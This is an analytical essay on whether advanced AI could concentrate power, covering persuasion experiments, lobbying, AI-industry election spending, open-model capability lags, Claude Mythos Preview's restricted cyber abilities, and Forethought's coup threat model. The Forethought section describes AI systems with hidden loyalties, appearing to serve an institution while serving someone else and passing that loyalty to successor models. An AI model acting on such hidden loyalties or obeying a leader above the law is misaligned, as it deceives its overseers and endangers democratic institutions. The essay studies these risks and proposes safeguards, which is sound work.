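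A developer with a secret method of training models to persuade could therefore have an edge over everyone else, but it might not last. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. When this second model chose among at least 12 possible replies, a small open-weight model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

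People's choice of candidate is harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in Nature. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where fewer people probably had firm views, the shifts reached double digits. Political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

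Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled humans, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best human persuaders.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
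| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI won by being fast, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a superintelligence might add little, because current AI already supplies about as many as a person can read. But it might also find a more persuasive method than volume, and no experiment on today's models could rule that out.

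Changing what people do seems to work differently from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, and arguments full of facts won the fewest. The gains came mostly from people who already agreed with the petition. AI might therefore help a campaign more by getting its own supporters to vote than by converting opponents, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition online.

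### Why a campaign is harder than a survey

All these experiments paid people to take part. In a real campaign, a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who chatted with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages.

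Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well on ordinary voters as on survey participants, while advertisements would have only 1% of the effect they had in surveys. The median expert they consulted expected 14%, which would reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, more persuasive.

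Most of the effect also fades within months. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5–10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before the election or keep talking to them.

A rival campaign would argue for the other side, but nobody did in these conversations. Suppose one campaign's AI moves a voter 13 points and the rival's canvassers move the same voter 7 points back. The net gain is 6 points, and if both campaigns have the AI, it is about zero. This assumes that the effects add up, which nobody has tested, but it suggests that much of the benefit of persuasive AI depends on the rival not having equally persuasive AI.

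Warnings also make AI less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a few sentences explaining that developers or users can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present evidence selectively, which cut the shift in opinion by about 48%. A label that only identifies the chatbot as AI does much less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a shift of 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with an "AI-generated" label, and 6.3 when people also saw the chatbot's instructions and purpose. Nearly everyone in that experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, which European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users since August 2026. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose works only if its operator is honest about it.

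Persuading voters requires getting their attention, which is easiest for a company whose chatbot they already use. Suppose an electorate has 10 million voters and a chatbot lastingly shifts two votes for every hundred people it reaches. A campaign that gets 1% of voters to talk to its chatbot would gain 2,000 votes, while a company whose assistant discusses politics with half the electorate could move 100,000. The company would have to hide its bias, because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people resist a model they think is partisan.

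Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a supplier could have this power even if every campaign had equal access to its AI, because the supplier decides which positions the model will argue for. Whoever trained a superintelligence would still make that decision if everyone had access to the same one.

### Lobbying and rule-making

A lobbyist needs to persuade far fewer people than a candidate does, and those people are already paying attention. Much of lobbying is also legal drafting, which AI is good at. A superintelligent lobbyist could read an entire legal code, find the definition whose rewording would help its client most, and draft an amendment that looks like a technical correction. Legislators with few staff might not notice the amendment's real effect.

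Legislators have long relied on lobbyists to help draft bills. Schneier and Sanders, in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, observe that asking an AI tool is becoming just as easy. In 2023 a Brazilian city councillor used AI, without asking anyone's permission, to write a law that passed. Drafting bills with AI could weaken lobbyists, but it would give some of their influence to the company that supplies the AI.

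Public consultations are easy to flood. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net-neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Most of the fakes were crude copies. AI could write comments that each raise a different technical objection. American agencies must answer significant objections, so a flood of these could delay a rule for years even if none changed an official's mind.

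Greater resources may help lobbyists less than most people assume. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years. The side with more money and lobbyists was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted, and on most issues policy did not change. One reason for the small advantage was that rich and poor groups often joined the same side, so the two sides' resources were roughly balanced. A lone holder of superintelligence would upset that balance in favor of whichever side it joined.

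Later studies disagree about how much the rich influence policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) found that policy followed the preferences of wealthy Americans and business groups, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on most of the issues in the data, and that when they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more than half the time.

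Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law very little but still returned more than 130% on average. If a clause is worth $500 million to a company, even a one-percentage-point increase in its chance of passing is worth $5 million. An AI that made lobbying nearly free could pursue thousands of clauses, including ones worth too little to interest a human lobbyist.

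### AI companies' money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics, using success in one sphere to gain power in another, which Walzer's theory condemns. Two networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules set nationally, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

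NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. These win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

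The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First's side spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. In the general election, two committees on the industry's side spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Democrats campaigned against the technology industry's money, so some of it may have helped the candidates it was meant to defeat.

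Money probably matters more when few voters are paying attention. About 74% of the two sides' spending on federal candidates up to 20 October went to primaries. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future thought it could do more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may also decide to leave AI alone, which would not show up in a count of seats.

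### Control inside government

Elected leaders have less control than they appear to, because they rely on thousands of officials who can delay an order, interpret it narrowly, leak it or refuse it. Schneier and Sanders argue that automation weakens this check by giving people at the top more control over what happens below them. A president may need years to change how a department works, but if an AI ran the department, the president could change its instructions in an afternoon.

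Ohio has used AI over five years to revise its whole administrative code. The project's leaders say the aim is to delete millions of words of outdated or redundant text. A government could use the same method to remove every provision that burdens business, or every protection for a group it dislikes.

Schneier and Sanders don't think AI has to favour the powerful. A candidate for governor of Tokyo used an AI avatar to answer more than 8,000 questions from voters, and candidates challenging members of the US Congress have used AI for work that once needed a large staff. These tools help outsiders compete for office but do little to restrain whoever wins.

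### Forethought's three risk factors

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely to do so. Their report for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. They identify three things that would make a coup easier.

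One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems replaced those people and put the leader's orders above the law, nobody would be left to refuse. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since the public and other institutions would press for AI that obeys the law. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces, the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and the threat of war could hurry a military into using systems it hadn't checked properly.

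Another risk is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Today, building in such a loyalty would take a lot of technical work by people who might report it. If AI did most of the research at an AI company, the chief executive might need no human help to do it. One generation of models could also pass its hidden loyalty on to the next, so the problem might begin long before any government bought and tested a model.

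The third factor, exclusive access, is closest to Zuckerberg's scenario. Forethought expects access to powerful AI to narrow, both between AI projects and within them, though it accepts that rival parties could keep one another in check if everyone had the same powerful AI.

Rising costs would leave fewer projects competing. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. The high fixed cost of training tends to favour one large supplier. If AI began to do AI research, the first project to reach that point might pull far ahead. A government might merge the projects into one to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A project with a long enough head start could extend its lead by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

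The remaining projects would probably keep their AI's most dangerous abilities from the public for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and release the rest only after months of internal use. If AI were improving very quickly, a delay of a few months could leave the public version far weaker than the internal one.

Many employees on a project now use the strongest models because they need them for their work. As the models became more dangerous, security rules would give fewer employees full access, but a chief executive or head of state might be able to demand an exemption. Senior people also decide who gets computing power. Once AI could do the research itself, the human researchers would no longer need access, and only a handful of executives might still have it. They could also hide how capable their models were. When Forethought published the report in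 April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

Each step is plausible, but the conclusion needs most of them to happen together. So far the frontier has not narrowed to one project. Big Technology counts five to seven leading laboratories in 2026, more than the three that Forethought named as having led a major benchmark. The argument about access inside a company doesn't depend on how many companies lead, because a few people could control each of several equally matched companies, though each group would then have strong rivals.

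### Whether cleverness is enough to hold power

Political power depends on legitimacy, force and cooperation as well as good plans. Even a brilliant strategist can do no harm if nobody obeys, and soldiers' loyalty to the constitution, rather than a lack of ideas, stops most people who could stage a coup. Forethought agrees that this is why mature democracies seldom have coups, but argues that automation would remove the need for cooperation. A plotter would not need the whole army either, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside.

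This reply depends on the assumption that governments will hand over armed force to AI. If they keep humans in command and in the ranks, the objection largely holds for a sudden coup. It is weaker for an elected leader who already has legitimacy and uses exclusive access to superintelligence to win large majorities, find legal loopholes and enforce old laws only against opponents. That leader could remove checks on their power one at a time without asking soldiers to do anything illegal.

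States can also regulate a company, break it up or take it over. A chief executive has no army, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can put heavy pressure on an AI developer. Forethought recommends more government oversight, but warns that a single government-run project would raise the risk of a coup, because senior officials could gain exclusive access to its AI. It therefore advises governments to centralise development only if necessary to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Regulators might be unable to judge a company's models if only the company's own AI could check them.

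Rivals tend to combine against anyone who becomes too strong. Legislatures, courts, other companies and foreign governments would all have reason to resist. Forethought's remedies rely on the same tendency. Powerful people don't know in advance who will be able to seize control, so they have an interest in agreeing on safeguards now, and a coalition could defend those safeguards later. But rivals can combine only against a threat they know about, and a leader with exclusive access to superintelligence could hide the threat until resistance was hopeless. Coup leaders often succeed by convincing potential opponents that they have already lost.

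Forethought proposes a narrower remedy for exclusive access than Zuckerberg does. It would share AI for strategy and general intellectual work as widely as safety allows, ideally with the public, and at least with legislators, auditors and many of a company's own staff. It would keep weapons design under close government supervision, and let defenders use powerful hacking abilities to secure critical systems while several people monitored that use. This could stop one person from overpowering a government, and it wouldn't require giving every citizen a superintelligence.

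## How long capability gaps last

The main counterargument to Zuckerberg's thought experiment is that capability gaps close quickly because rivals copy whatever works. If so, it could matter little that few parties hold the best AI on any given day, because many others would have something as good a few months later.

### Leaks and imitation before AI

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturers how soon their rivals learned about their new technology. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) reported that rivals usually knew of a decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. They learned from employees who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, and by taking products apart. Major projects often took several years, so rivals could learn of one before it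 was finished.

A firm that knows how a product works may still be unable to make it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. But in about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, usually because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked.

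In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001), Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort measured how long it took competitors to enter the market after the commercial launch of each of 46 major new products. The time fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They thought the main reason was that knowledge and skilled people had come to move more easily between firms.

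William Nordhaus asked how much innovators gain before the copying starts to hurt. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he used data on productivity and profits from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society. He estimated that they captured about 7% of the benefit at first, and that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year while the benefit to everyone else continued. If future benefits count for about 9% less with each year of delay, the innovator's share is

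0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2%

The 2% figure is an average for a whole economy, and 2% of an enormous benefit can still be a fortune. It also applies to inventions that make society richer, so it gives little reassurance about purely relative advantages, such as having a better lawyer.

Some gaps have lasted far longer than these averages. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and midwives in London, invented the obstetric forceps around 1600 and kept the design secret for more than a century, reportedly by carrying the instrument in a closed box and blindfolding the mother. More recently, the Dutch company ASML brought to market in the 2010s the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it is still their only seller. Much of the underlying physics is public, but a competitor would have to reproduce decades of engineering and a network of specialised suppliers.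 At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese project had built a prototype but had not yet made working chips with it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match the best closed ones roughly indicates how long a released capability stays exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

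When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since then, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. Raschka also calculated the lag at release for earlier models:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 |
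| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Ergo was the best American open-weight model but not the best overall, so its long lag doesn't mean the gap widened in December. The other four show no steady trend. In *Prediction*, a post for the AI company Doubleword, Jamie Dborin had forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a three-month lag that day.

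Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by averaging the lag over a period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. This test favours open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would raise the average to six months.

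The measured lag depends as much on the choice of tests as on the rule. Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 are counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so on his index Llama had caught up with GPT-4o by July. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* uses other benchmarks, on which the first open model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of more than seven months.

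Open models also lag less on tests their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, the three- and four-month figures are too low for someone who wants help with a new legal problem, because no developer could have tuned a model to it.

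### The lag in cybersecurity

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. It used a separate index of cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index.

Epoch's estimate is compatible with Raschka's figure of three months. Epoch measured a narrower skill, in which closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, and published its estimate about three weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

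*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the gap also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI calls this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed.

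Open models sometimes trail closed ones by less in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged the open model GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to a closed model from six months earlier, December 2025, but similar in cyber ability to one from February 2026.

### Who can run the models

Some downloadable models are too large to run at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. But Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 specialised chips in its set-up for running it. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on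 a single chip scored 23 points below.

Most people would therefore rent an open model from a hosting company, and they still wouldn't depend on the model's developer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware lagged the frontier by up to a year.

Large AI companies catch up with one another sooner. Between February and April 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 158 on Epoch AI's general index, which has a margin of error of several points for a single model. On that evidence, only a few companies had the best AI, as the premise assumes, but no company had it alone.

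### Why AI capabilities spread

Published research gives rivals much of what they need to catch up. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. Laboratories now publish less about their strongest models, but releasing a model still shows rivals that its capabilities are achievable. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own training method.

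Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where many leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone. The developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested this using DeepSeek's own R1 model as the teacher. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and another of the same size on answers that R1 had written. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first model solved 47% and the distilled model solved 73%, still short of R1's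 80%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the whole explanation, because Moonshot had also built a much larger model than before. Zuckerberg defends distillation in the Meta essay on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so a laboratory can block it completely by keeping a model to itself.

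Followers can also concentrate their effort. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve a wide range of customers, while a smaller developer can focus on the most valuable uses. Z.ai's flagship models, for example, have handled only text. A follower can therefore score about as well as the leaders on a coding benchmark while remaining far behind in other areas.

Imitating a leading model also seems to take much less computing power than building one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. By Epoch's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computing power as training GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither figure includes failed experiments, but the saving looks larger than the 35% that Mansfield and his colleagues found for industrial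 products.

Competition gives companies a reason to use all these methods. A developer that is behind can attract customers by giving its model away, as Meta and several Chinese companies have done. The spread of capabilities could still slow down. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training on live user feedback as an area closed laboratories could dominate. Open-weight developers get little of that feedback because their models often run on other people's computers.

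### A short lag and a lasting lead

Rivals may copy each advance within three months and still never catch up, because a leader that keeps improving its models will have a better one by then. Someone facing Zuckerberg in court, for example, would always have an AI lawyer three months out of date. How much that matters depends on how much AI improves in three months.

Zuckerberg says that rivals copy innovations within months, but he still considers a two-month lead very valuable. In the Meta essay, he argues that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced one at a given price. A company that stays two months ahead can therefore win customers all year, even though rivals soon copy each invention. Rapid copying weakens his thought experiment, in which the lone litigant's advantage seems to have no end, but the value of a short lead supports his broader worry about who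 leads.

The same lag matters more in some contests than in others. Many lawsuits take more than a year, so an opponent could get an equally good AI before the trial, although the AI would come too late to change a contract signed in the meantime. A trader can profit from a better forecast within an afternoon. A political campaign with a three-month lead in persuasion could use it for the whole time most voters are paying attention, and the winner would hold office for years.

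### Models that only their developers can use

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Laboratories use their models before releasing them, so their staff are further ahead of the public than the published lags imply. If a company uses a model internally for two months before release, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, the company's staff had that level of capability five months before people who rely on open models.

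Companies rarely say how long they have a model before releasing it, but a few dates are public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. It announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. OpenAI spent part of that time on safety testing and further training, so the released versions differed from the early ones. These cases don't establish a typical delay, and a company that used AI to speed up its own work might have more reason to wait.

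In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use a growing number of their best systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems are in service. They reason that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. Keeping it private would also stop competitors from learning what it can do. How far open-weight models lag would then be a poor guide to the real capability gap, because outsiders would see the results of the leading model's work but could not measure the model itself.

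Disclosure rules only partly cover the AI models that companies use internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company could therefore use a superhuman AI litigator or lobbyist internally without having to report it under that provision.

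Zuckerberg proposes in the Meta essay that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models. Officials would then learn about new abilities sooner, and he accepts that the government might also need "some period of advantage" in using them. The company would no longer be the only one to know about these abilities, but for a time only the company and the government would have access to them.

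### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of exclusive access to a powerful model. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic said it would not release the model generally but would let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws.

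The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic and many of the partners had been using the model for weeks. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials but chose the members itself. It suggested in the announcement that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in early June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

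Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit known flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its lead over its nearest competitor was smaller, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, was about three months ahead of the same trend.

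Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding unknown flaws. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the increase might reflect the money spent on searching as much as the model's skill. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

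On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic gave the public access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the restricted one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that safeguards would send questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. The public thus got most of the restricted model's abilities, but not the ones that had led Anthropic to restrict it.

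Three days later, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026), the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, because of a technique that let users scan code for vulnerabilities. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. It called the flaw minor and said that GPT-5.5 had it too. Anthropic later resumed sales, but the order showed that a government could also decide overnight who had access.

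Meanwhile, other developers were catching up on the restricted abilities. In July, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, American and British government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's code. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 such attacks. But on 14 August Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first offered the model only to selected security partners. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later.

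Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on the same browser benchmark. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Judging by this one test, an ability that Anthropic restricted in April was available for anyone to download less than five months later. Epoch's broader index, which shows a lag of six to seven months, suggests that parts of the lead lasted somewhat longer.

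A five-month lead is short for a company selling software but long enough for a hacker, who may need only hours to break into a system and can keep what they steal after everyone else has caught up.

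## How a temporary lead could become permanent

A five-month lead can matter for decades if it gives its holder an advantage that rivals can't undo later. The holder might use its AI to improve AI faster, so that the gap grows. Or it might use the lead to acquire land, patents, favourable laws or other assets that keep their value after rivals catch up.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose every developer's AI doubles in capability every d months, and the leader is L months ahead. The leader's AI is then

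2^(L/d)

times as capable as its rivals'. The best current figure for d comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. The table shows what a three-month lead is worth at that speed and at two faster ones. The last column puts the ratio into Hirshleifer and Osborne's contest formula, for a weak case that would win 20% of the time with equal lawyers.

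| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Chance of winning the weak case (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 31% |
| 1 month | 8 times | 67% |
| Half a month | 64 times | 94% |

The last column is only an illustration, because METR measures the length of tasks, not skill in court, let alone power. An AI that can handle an 18-hour task isn't necessarily 1.8 times as persuasive as one that can handle a ten-hour task. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another. The doubling time itself looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. With that change, a three-month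 lead still multiplies the length of task an AI can handle by about 1.7 to 1.9.

If progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with two economies that both grow as e^(t²), one of them a unit of time ahead of the other. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. Under steady exponential growth the ratio would stay the same, and if progress slowed towards a ceiling, the follower would catch up.

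*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that the first developer to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead the "dominance doctrine". It quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles have barely begun, but in 2026 rivals were still matching one another within months.

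### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

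Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that explaining the speed-up might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic has methods that its rivals have not yet copied.

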